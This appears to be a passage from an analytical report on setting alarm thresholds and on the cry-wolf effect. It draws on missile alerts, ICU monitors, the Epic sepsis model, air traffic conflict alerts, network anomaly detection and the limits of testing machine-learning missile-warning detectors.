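After Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false missile alert in January 2018, military officials confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, yet the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. It had no cancellation message ready. The agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a message for withdrawing one. The prepared message may be just as valuable as the two-person rule, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how long people believe it.

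Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined tweets about Hawaii's false missile alert. Before the alert was corrected, many people were trying to find out whether it was genuine. Afterwards, people complained that they had not known how to protect themselves, and some expressed distrust of the authorities. This is weak evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because people who tweet are not typical of the public and Hawaii has not had a real missile attack that would show how people respond.

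Officials can also withdraw an early alert as the evidence improves. In April 2023 the Japanese government told people on the northern island of Hokkaido to take shelter from a North Korean missile, then canceled the warning when it determined that the missile would not land there. Waiting for a better estimate of the missile's path would have avoided the false alarm, but it would have left people less time to take shelter if the first estimate had been right.

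Ukraine offers better evidence of how behavior changes over time, because its people have heard thousands of sirens since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used mobile phone location data to measure how much people moved after an alert during the early months of the war, and found that the response weakened as the months passed. They estimated that 8% to 15% of civilian casualties later in that period could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did in the first weeks.

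False alarms may not be the main cause of the decline, even though it looks like a cry-wolf effect. People can get used to real danger as well as to false warnings, and work, sleep and school become harder to interrupt as a war goes on. Some of the decline may also reflect sensible adaptation. A family that has started sleeping in its hallway or basement does not need to move when the siren sounds, and phone data would show this as no response.

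Ukraine's alert rules make frequent false alarms inevitable. Officials have sounded sirens nationwide when a Russian MiG-31K fighter takes off, because the aircraft can carry a ballistic missile that arrives within minutes of release. Many of these flights end without an attack. Waiting for a launch would avoid those false alarms but could leave people too little time to reach a shelter. Alerts have also traditionally covered whole regions, though several regions now issue them for smaller districts. As with tornado warnings, smaller alert areas disturb fewer people without requiring stronger evidence of an attack.

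In the June 2025 war with Iran, Israel's Home Front Command issued alerts in stages. Iranian ballistic missiles take more than ten minutes to arrive, so the command could notify people by phone soon after a launch to get close to a shelter. Sirens then sounded only in the areas under threat, usually about a minute and a half before impact, as the signal to go inside. The command sent a separate message when people could leave.

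The early notice needs less evidence than the siren because moving closer to a shelter is less disruptive than staying in one. It can still be a burden if it comes several times a night, and a person who sleeps through it loses most of its benefit. Staged alerts also have to be easy to tell apart. Otherwise, people who treat every notice as a siren lose as much sleep as they would with a single low threshold, and those who treat the siren as another notice may not reach the shelter in time.

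### Cheap responses and a thinking enemy

The earthquake calculation applies directly to theater missile warning. Taking shelter takes troops a few minutes and may save their lives, so r is high, which supports the American doctrine of "assured" warning. Launching a nuclear missile is more like shutting down the reactor, but the destruction it causes is irreversible.

The public also gets feedback that strategic warning crews do not. People in a town usually know within an hour whether a tornado came, and over the years they see some warnings come true, which may be why most keep some trust in a system with a false-alarm ratio above 70%. A strategic warning crew sees only false alarms, so its trust has to come from training and knowledge of how the sensors work. The cry-wolf effect, which is modest for tornado warnings, could therefore be stronger in such a crew, although the crew's procedures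 and professional duty counteract it.

An enemy can adapt to the alert threshold, unlike a tornado or an earthquake. Russia can send people across Ukraine into shelters by flying a single MiG-31K, whether or not it plans to fire. If Ukraine raised its threshold to end this disruption, Russia could use the same kind of flight for a real attack with less warning. Smaller alert areas and staged responses are safer ways to deal with frequent false alarms, because they reduce the disruption from each one without letting the enemy do more before an alert is triggered.

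## Field studies of alarms watched by professionals

Nurses, air traffic controllers and computer security analysts are closer to a missile warning crew than the public is, because they are trained staff who handle machine alarms throughout a shift. Most members of the public hear a few warnings a year, and responding is not their job. Some of the alarms that professionals receive are real, so researchers can check how staff handle those.

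### Alarms in intensive care

A monitor in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a set limit. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day count at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that averaged 350 alarms per bed per day. One unit averaged 771, or about one every two minutes. At that rate, one bed produces about as many alarms in eight hours as NORAD held conferences on possible threats in all of 1983. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded a lower rate in a coronary care unit, about 11 alarms an hour, with nearly half coming from pumps, ventilators and other equipment rather than the patient monitors.

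Estimates of how many alarms are false depend on what counts as false. In one older study, the staff of a children's unit classified 2,176 alarms over seven days. They judged 68% to be false and attributed another 26% to their own handling of the patient or equipment. Counting both groups as false raises the rate to about 94%. Only 5.5% of alarms led to a change in treatment. Reviews also differ in what they count. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false, while *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that 85% to 99% are false or clinically insignificant.

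Alarms that staff cause themselves are a poor reason to change a threshold. The monitor may be reading correctly, and a limit loose enough to prevent these alarms could also prevent one for a patient in trouble. It would be better to signal to the monitor when a nurse is at the bedside, just as Norway's launch notice would have helped the Russian radar crews in 1995 if it had reached them.

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms, and that each nurse responds to 150 to 400 alarms per patient while on duty. For a nurse with one patient and a 12-hour shift, that is about 40 to 100 seconds per alarm. Barrett and colleagues assumed that a missile warning crew would need an average of 3.5 minutes per alarm.

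Evidence that so many alarms slow people's responses is weaker than the size of the problem might suggest. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* describes a 2005 and 2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, 78% of whom said that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms when they shouldn't. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths linked to neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. Some staff clearly switch alarms off, and some patients die after alarms that nobody answers. But a survey records opinions, and a count of deaths without a comparison group can't show whether units with fewer false alarms respond faster.

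*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* gives the often-cited figure that only 5% to 13% of monitor alarms lead to a clinical response. This is close to the share of alarms that needed a response in the children's unit, so the low figure is not by itself evidence of neglect. The records also look the same whether a nurse checked the patient and rightly did nothing or never looked.

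Nurses can also change the threshold themselves. *Effectiveness of application of a manual* lists widening the limits to unsafe ranges and silencing the alarm altogether among the effects of alarm fatigue. A hospital that sets a low threshold to avoid missing anything may therefore end up with a very high one in practice, and its official settings will not show this. To know its real threshold, a warning center would have to record what crews mute and dismiss as well as what the software flags.

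### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model, many apparently without testing it on their own patients.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published the best-known outside test of the Epic sepsis model in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in that test, at the standard threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and 12% of its alerts were true. At those rates, in a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, the model would flag about one patient in six and miss two-thirds of the cases.

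The model had looked better in the developer's own tests. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion, but the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert. A missile detector trained on data that include a crew's reactions could score misleadingly well for the same reason.

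Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the outside results agreed with Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model.

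Most of the alerts were still false. The table shows each health system at the threshold that caught 60% of its cases, with d′ calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score (0 to 100) | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 87% | 1.2 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 74% | 1.4 |
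| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 75% | 1.8 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 80% | 2.0 |

The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. MetroHealth's model was the best at separating sick patients from healthy ones, but sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, so a larger share of alerts were false there than at Oregon or Emory.

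Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases caught, because Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic before the new model could score them reliably. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. The excluded patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If they are counted as misses, Michigan's threshold caught about 42% of the sepsis cases there.

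In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the number of false alarms depends on the unit of counting. They ran the new model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and this method counts a patient who sets off ten false alerts only once. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse would experience, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

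Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts about the same patient, for example for eight hours. Muting reduces interruptions, but Tuttle and colleagues found that it lowered the area under the curve to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that looks false at the time, and muting then hides the alerts that come closer to the illness. This does little harm if staff watch the patient closely after the first alert, but if they dismiss it, they may get no other warning. A missile warning center that muted a sensor after a false alarm would run the same risk. A safer rule would let a repeat alert through if its score had risen.

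Neither study measured how often staff acted on the alerts or whether more patients survived. In Boston the model ran silently, so staff never saw its alerts. Silent running is a good way to choose a threshold because it shows how many alarms each setting would produce before anyone has to deal with them. It also avoids a problem Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their study. A live alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers later use to label a case as sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

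### Air traffic conflict alerts

Conflict alert software warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to get too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect in records of 495 alerts from American centers that handle aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

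Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. The records gave no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly, so they seem to have used good judgment in leaving those alerts unanswered. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at these centers than at others.

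Wickens and colleagues say this is because the controllers were watching the traffic on radar and often changed an aircraft's course before the software warned them. The alerts backed up judgments the controllers had already made, so they seldom learned anything new from a true alert and found false ones only a small nuisance. By contrast, the student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also had a flying task, and they complied less as false alerts increased.

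The exception was conflicts that were hard to picture from the radar display. Controllers depended more on the system to detect these conflicts, yet they acted on a smaller share of its alerts about them. A machine learning detector has the most to offer in this situation because it can find patterns that people can't see, but people also have the least basis here for deciding whether to believe it.

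Studies differ in how they count false alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at air traffic control centers were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that controllers ignored could be counted as a nuisance. This makes the estimates a poor test for a cry-wolf effect.

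Two fatal collisions near airports are less reassuring. In July 2022, two small planes collided at North Las Vegas Airport after one lined up for the wrong runway. The controller, tired from extensive overtime, warned neither pilot and later described the conflict alerts as "white noise", according to AVweb's *NTSB Final Report In On Fatal 2022 North Las Vegas Collision*. The airport's parallel runways are closer together than recommended, which may help explain why normal traffic set off so many alerts.

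On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The controller's conflict alert had started 26 seconds earlier, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation to the National Transportation Safety Board. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet but did not issue the safety alert that the rules called for. Wilson (2026), in another presentation to the board, called conflict alerts "common" at that tower and listed desensitization as a concern. The alert looked and sounded the same no matter how serious the conflict was.

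The cry-wolf effect is too simple an explanation for the Washington collision. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the alert was one of nearly half a dozen that evening. That is very few by hospital standards. The controller was handling 12 aircraft in the last 90 seconds, and about ten minutes earlier had told a supervisor that he felt "a little overwhelmed". He also expected the helicopter's crew to see the jet and avoid it, as crews there routinely did. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* (2026) includes the placement of the helicopter route and the tower's workload in the official cause, but not the frequency of alerts.

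The NTSB still recommended that the aviation authority grade its conflict alerts by severity and train controllers to use the new version. That seems sensible, because an overloaded controller who hears the same sound for every conflict has to look at the screen to find out which ones can wait.

### Setting the threshold by staff capacity

Computer security analysts often have more data than they can inspect. Part of their software looks for known attacks, and another part, called anomaly detection, flags anything unusual, which may be a new attack. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, write that a slightly wrong threshold can produce tens of thousands of alerts an hour. They propose starting from the number of alerts staff can handle.

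Their method works on any detector that has a probability model of normal traffic. For each new event, the detector calculates a p-value, which is the probability that the model would produce an event at least as unusual as this one. By definition, no more than one normal event in 1,000 has a p-value of 0.001 or less. So if N events arrive in an hour and staff can check M of them, the rule is:

**Alert when the p-value is at or below M/N.**

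If the model is right, the average number of alerts will be at most M. The rule, like a cap on the false-alarm rate, requires no priors or loss function. The same threshold also works for thousands of different detectors, because a p-value means the same thing for each.

Bridges and colleagues tested the rule on five and a half hours of simulated network traffic with an attack mixed in. They ran 2,492 detectors, two for each computer address on the internal network, which produced about 1.57 million scores. They assumed analysts could check one alert a minute. One version of the rule used a fixed threshold based on the total number of scores, and the other recalculated the threshold every minute from the latest traffic.

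| Threshold (p-value) | Alerts per minute | Attack events flagged | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003, a common choice | 14 | 7.6% | 27% |
| 0.000215, from the rule | 0.64 | 0.40% | 14% |
| Recalculated every minute | 0.43 | 0.21% | About 32% |

The rule kept the workload within the limit, while the common choice exceeded it by a factor of 14. Flagging 0.4% of attack events may be enough, because an intrusion consists of many events and analysts need to notice only one. The last figure in the table involves a correction, because Bridges and colleagues give 32% as the share of alerts that were real, but their hit and false-alarm rates imply about 67%. The 32% is probably the share that were false.

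The recalculated threshold did worse because traffic nearly doubled during the attack. With more events and the same staff, the rule required stronger evidence just as the real attack arrived. Bridges and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the way they had combined the traffic files. They also point out that an attacker who can flood the network could push the p-value threshold towards zero and avoid detection. They propose a separate detector to monitor the volume of traffic.

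The limit is also only an average. When the simulated attacker began scanning the network, the recalculated threshold still let through nearly 50 alerts at once. Checking them all would take these analysts almost an hour, so someone would have to decide which to check first.

Staff capacity would hardly restrict a strategic missile warning center on an ordinary day. The example machine from the section on decision theory makes one judgment a minute and has a d′ of 6. If its crew could check one false alarm a day, the threshold could be as low as 3.2, and the machine would miss only about 0.3% of attacks. If the number of events rose tenfold in a war and the crew stayed the same size, setting the threshold by capacity would raise it to 3.8, and the machine would miss 1.4% of attacks. The likelihood-ratio rule would usually lower the threshold in a war. A center that sets its threshold by capacity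 therefore needs reserve staff for a crisis, or it will become less sensitive when the danger is greatest.

The method also tests the detector's model of normal events. If the model is accurate, operators know how many alerts to expect, so a large excess shows that the model is wrong. Bridges and colleagues checked other researchers' detector, which used a bell curve to describe normal traffic on a real office network. A threshold that should have produced two alerts produced more than 60, because unusual but harmless events were far more common than the bell curve implied. The same weakness makes very strict missile warning thresholds hard to trust. A warning center could run this check in peacetime, since it requires no attacks.

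### When professionals keep responding

The share of false alarms does not by itself explain who keeps responding to alarms. Controllers at air traffic centers where 58% of alerts were false neglected true alerts no more than controllers at centers where 28% were false. Nurses face a much higher share of false alarms and report ignoring and disabling alarms, but they also face hundreds of alarms a day, so either the share or the number could be responsible. The security study can't settle the question because Bridges and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure what analysts did with them.

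Access to other evidence seems to matter more. The controllers handling traffic between airports could see most conflicts developing on their screens and had time to act before the alert. The Washington controller also had a radar screen, but he had 26 seconds and was managing 12 aircraft. A true alarm is most likely to go unanswered when the person who hears it is too busy to check it and has a ready explanation for why it is harmless. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on comparing a study of ordinary operations with accident investigations.

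Like the controllers who handle aircraft between airports, a strategic warning crew gets few serious alarms and can compare them with sensor data. But those controllers found that more than half of their alerts were true, while a strategic crew has never had a true one. A theater warning crew in a war is more like the Washington tower's controllers, because it faces several events at once and has seconds to deal with each. Extra staff and alarms graded by severity would probably help that crew more than a higher threshold.

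The controllers also succeeded because they did much of the machine's job themselves. If a warning center has a machine learning detector monitor the sensor data while the crew waits for alarms, the crew will no longer have its own assessment to compare with the detector's. Having the crew keep analyzing the data between alarms would preserve that check, but it would eliminate most of the labor savings the detector was supposed to provide.

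## What tests of machine learning detectors can and cannot show

How far a crew can rely on a machine learning detector depends on its error rates. The United States already uses some machine learning for missile warning, but governments and manufacturers have published almost no error rates for such detectors.

### Filtering false missile tracks

Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false missile tracks is the best-documented project. The idea won an internal Space Force competition, as announced in Kane's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. According to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, the Space Force was tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In a proof-of-concept study on more than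 100,000 real and false tracks, the algorithms could remove 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70%.

At 6,500 events a month, a crew gets one about every seven minutes. Removing 80% of them would leave one about every 34 minutes, but the crew would still see 240 false tracks for every real one.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. They imply only five or six real events a month, while the Missile Warning Center recently handled about 320. The two counts probably cover different things, and without definitions outsiders can't tell how an 80% cut would affect operators on a shift.

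It is also unclear what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders says operators are shown fewer events, but a Northrop manager told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would still show a doubtful object to the operator, who would decide. If the software hides tracks it classifies as false, operators would not see a misclassified missile. If it only labels them, the crew could still catch the missile, but they would have as many tracks to look at as before, and the labels might sway them.

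The Space Force expected to accept the software by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gave 2025 as the start of operational use. There appears to be no public confirmation that either happened.

Another system did enter service on September 23, 2025, when the Space Force accepted new software for processing infrared satellite data at the Colorado squadron that runs the satellites. SciTec (2025), which developed the software as part of a program called FORGE, says it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and can detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. In its announcement, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, also promises more accuracy and faster detection. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

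### One score from many sensors

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited proposals for software to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The unit also asked for confidence scores and a record of where the data came from. It set no maximum false-alarm rate or miss rate, although a contract may do so later. The alerts are meant to support anything from an analyst who checks each one to a fully automated response, and these uses would need very different thresholds.

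Fusing data from several sensors makes good use of weak evidence and can keep a system working when one sensor fails. But one faulty sensor can outweigh the others.

Suppose a satellite and a radar each have a d′ of 4.24. Pooling their evidence gives a d′ of 6, the figure used in the earlier examples, and the system raises an alarm when the pooled score exceeds 4.81. If the radar detects nothing unusual and scores zero, the satellite can still set off the alarm by scoring 6.8. Few real attacks would score that high on one sensor, since attacks average 4.24 on each, but a computer fault might. If each sensor had to pass its own threshold, no satellite reading could set off the alarm by itself.

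A warning center could keep most of the benefit of pooling by adding a low minimum score for each sensor. If the satellite and the radar also each had to score at least 2, a satellite fault would cause a false alert only about 2% of the time, when the radar scored above 2 by chance. This minimum would lower the detection rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Intelligence reports can also be counted twice. If the reports raise the odds of an attack by a factor of 20 and the software has already included them in its score, a commander who considers them again will raise the odds by a factor of 400. The record of data sources that the solicitation requires would help prevent this if someone has time to read it.

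*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) argues that sensor fusion threatens dual phenomenology in China. China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require confirmation from both. But Chinese researchers, including some connected with a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have published methods for combining measurements from several sensors into one classification. An operator may then be unable to trace a detection to a particular sensor. With minutes to decide, operators might accept a high-confidence fused classification instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

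Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement, but acknowledge that secrecy makes this hard to judge. Their evidence is indirect. Journal articles show what engineers are working on, but commanders may still demand separate confirmation. The American solicitation is for much the same kind of fusion, and it does not show that the US has dropped its two-sensor rule.

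They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. Yet researchers at the Chinese air force's early warning academy have studied the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites, and in 2021 an expert used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation in the military's newspaper. Richter and Tom suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that China keeps independent confirmation. Such assessments would work much like the minimum scores described above.

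### Published results for similar detectors

The heat of a large missile is easy to detect. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that the exhaust plume of an intercontinental missile would produce a signal about 780,000 times as strong as the noise in a distant satellite's sensor. With the threshold set for a false-alarm probability of one in a million, detection is practically certain, and the calculated hit rate is still 99.89% for the warm body of a fast aircraft, whose signal is 7.8 times the noise.

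These are calculations, and they cover only noise inside the sensor, not real sources of heat such as sunlit clouds and forest fires. A false-alarm probability of one in a million is also less strict than it sounds, because a system making one judgment a minute would produce a false alarm about every two years.

The survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes rapid progress in finding small objects in infrared images since the rise of deep learning, but finding an object does not establish whether it is a missile.

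*Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019) gives more complete figures for a civilian system, which detects the vibrations of excavators along about 40 kilometers of cable. The cable acts as some 10,000 sensors, and the detector was allowed at most one false alarm a month across all of them. If the software checked each sensor once a second, it would make about 26 billion checks in that month.

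No single classification was reliable enough for that, so the software also had to track each suspected excavator over time. It needed 90 seconds of data to detect 99.9% of excavators within ten meters and stay within the limit. In Marsh's timeline, satellites flag a possible missile launch within about 30 seconds. A developer who reports a very low false-alarm rate should therefore also report how long the detector took to produce a result.

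The mix of events in the test also affects the false-alarm ratio. The excavator researchers compared their classifiers on 150,000 samples, of which 40,000 were excavators, whereas almost none would be on a real cable. A ratio measured on their samples would therefore be far too low. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) avoids this mistake by scoring its detectors on the full set of test images, in which burning pixels are extremely rare.

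### How much a clean record proves

Overall accuracy is a useless measure when attacks are this rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about every minute of peacetime. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a long run of correct "no attack" verdicts can convince crews that a system is more accurate than it is.

A test has to measure false alarms and misses separately, and a simple rule shows how much a perfect score is worth. If the true probability of an error is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the clean record, at the 95% confidence level:

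**upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3/n**

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Sixty detections in 60 launches therefore leave open a miss rate of up to 5%.

| What the developer wants to show | Evidence needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 5% of attacks | 60 detections |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 300 detections |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 3,000 detections |
| Fewer than one false alarm a year | 3 years |
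| Fewer than one a decade | 30 years |
| Fewer than one a century | 300 years |

At one judgment a minute, the last row requires about 158 million consecutive correct judgments, which takes 300 years. If the detector gives a single false alarm, the test must run for about 470 years instead. One miss in 60 launches, instead of none, raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to about 8%.

The same rule cannot give a single limit for the Northrop study, because the Space Force did not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If real tracks were as rare in the study as the Space Force says they are in operation, there were about 83, and losing none of them would be compatible with losing up to 3.5% in the long run. If half the tracks were real, the limit would be 0.006%. Both figures hold only if the developers tested the software on tracks they had not used to train it and the tracks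 were independent. Engineers learn much less from fifty missiles of one type fired in one salvo than from fifty different launches.

Running several sensors at once does not shorten the 300 years required. Ten satellites that each operated for 30 years without a false alarm would provide 300 satellite-years of data. But this would show only that each satellite has fewer than one false alarm a century, so the ten together have fewer than one a decade.

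Software updates make the problem worse, because each retrained version is a new detector. SciTec says it can now improve the operational system continuously and plans four more major deliveries in two years. That is roughly one every six months, and six months without a false alarm shows only that the rate is below about six a year. Engineers should run each new version on archived data, but even 15 years of archives without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about one in five years.

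Testing the machine and the crew separately would be much faster than testing them together. Three years without a false alarm would show that the machine raises fewer than one a year. If the crew then rejected all 300 of 300 realistic false alarms, it would probably accept fewer than 1% of such alarms. Multiplying these two limits gives a limit of about one false alarm a century that gets past both. This calculation is wrong if the machine and the crew make the same mistakes, so the 300 alarms would have to include some caused by faults that also corrupt the crew's own data.

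Theater warning is much easier to test than strategic warning. Three weeks of testing are enough to show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm a week, which may be acceptable if the alarm only sends troops to shelter. In a war with hundreds of launches a day, a few days could provide 300 detections. Tests can therefore determine a theater threshold, but a strategic threshold will always depend partly on assumptions nobody has been able to check.

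### Missiles that were not in the training data

Falcone and colleagues argue that missile launches are too infrequent to train a detector well. This is no longer true of short-range missiles, because recent wars have provided many examples, but it is still true of a large attack by intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles. Such an attack matters most for strategic warning, and there are no examples of one.

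Developers can train detectors on simulated attacks when they lack real data, but the simulations depend on intelligence about the enemy's missiles. If the intelligence is wrong, the training data will be wrong too. Testing may not reveal the mistake, because engineers are likely to build the test attacks from the same intelligence. A detector could then score 100% on simulated missiles that differ from the enemy's real ones.

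New missiles pose a similar risk. In an example from Falcone and colleagues, a detector trained too narrowly on Russian and Chinese missiles misclassifies a new North Korean one. Northrop's manager accepted that developers would have to add new weapons to the training data as countries build them. Developers can add a weapon only after someone has observed or correctly predicted it.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain why such errors are hard to foresee. Training fits a curve through known examples. The curve is close to the truth where examples are plentiful, but it can take almost any value where there are few, and the model still gives an answer there with no sign that it is unreliable. Developers estimate the model's accuracy on examples held back from the training data, so the estimate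 is a poor guide to its accuracy on events unlike any of those examples.

Even a modest change in missile design can make a detector miss many more attacks. Newer missiles burn faster and dimmer, according to ASDNews' *1st Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite* (2025), a manufacturer's press release. The illustrative machine with a d′ of 6 and a threshold of 4.81 misses 12% of attacks. If a new missile's signal were a fifth weaker, the machine would miss half of them. Its false alarm rate would stay at 0.4 a year, so operators could not detect the change from its peacetime record.

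*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a report by the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), assesses the American missile defense network, which uses the same infrared satellites and warning radars as early warning systems. The office found that adversaries have been developing missiles faster than the US can build realistic targets and computer models of them, a problem it has reported since 2021. Tests have included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming and the number of missiles in an attack. The Missile Defense Agency was developing a simulation of the whole system but withdrew its funding in 2024.

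*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that the defense secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's test office by more than half in May 2025, and that the office then planned to oversee 152 programs instead of 251. Still, the office found the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real combat in 2025 highly valuable for improving software. That combat included the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, so the lessons apply mainly to regional missiles.

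### From peace to crisis

An alert threshold tuned in peacetime can be wrong in wartime even if the missiles are of familiar types. Two kinds of distribution shift can cause this, and only one has a simple remedy.

The first is a change in the base rate. Suppose a detector's probabilities are correct when there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, and a new track gets a score of 50%. The evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 1,200 to turn odds of 1 to 1,200 into even odds. In a war with 12 false tracks for every real one, the same evidence would mean a 99% chance of a missile. A crew that still saw "50%" would be too slow to believe the warning. Designers can correct for this by displaying the likelihood ratio or by letting the crew enter the current base rate.

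The second is a change in what the signals look like. War brings explosions, burning fuel, jamming and damaged sensors. If these raised harmless events' scores by just half a standard deviation, the illustrative machine's false alarms would increase from about 0.4 a year to 4. Adjusting the base rate would not fix this, because the likelihood ratios would be wrong. In the earlier tests on cloudy satellite pictures, some models' confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed.

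Small probabilities are difficult to calibrate even without any shift. To check that one in 1,000 tracks with a certain score is a missile, engineers might collect 10,000 such tracks and find ten missiles. The true figure could still be anywhere from about one in 540 to one in 2,100. Engineers can at least run this check for identifying missiles, since satellites detect real launches every week, but they can't run it for identifying attacks on the homeland, because no launch has ever been one.

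The right alert threshold for the Epic sepsis model can differ widely between hospitals, even though they treat the same disease. Conditions in peacetime and in a nuclear crisis probably differ more than conditions at two hospitals, and a warning center cannot first run the detector through a few crises with its alerts hidden from operators to find the right threshold.

### An opponent who hides or imitates signals

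These test statistics all treat attacks as draws from a fixed population, but an enemy chooses how to attack. If a detector misses 1% of test missiles because it always misses one rare type, an enemy who learns this can use only that type, and the miss rate becomes 100%. A long test record doesn't protect against this, because it measures only average performance.

Falcone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of spoofing, or feeding false data into a warning system. One hides real missiles, which they think a major nuclear power would be more likely to try, to shorten the time for a response. The other shows missiles that are not there, and might appeal to a terrorist group or a smaller state that wanted to provoke a war between others.

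If an opponent can fake an attack, there is a limit to how reliable an alarm can be. Suppose a real attack and a convincing fake are equally likely in a given year. Then only half of the alarms they cause will be for real attacks. Improving the detector does not help, because a perfect imitation gets the same score as a real attack. The crew needs evidence from another channel that the opponent could not also have faked.

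An opponent may also interfere earlier, while developers are training the detector. In *On the Precipice*, Peter Hays (2026) lists poisoned training data among the risks of using AI in nuclear command. A country that knows its test launches are being recorded could also make them look different from its wartime launches.

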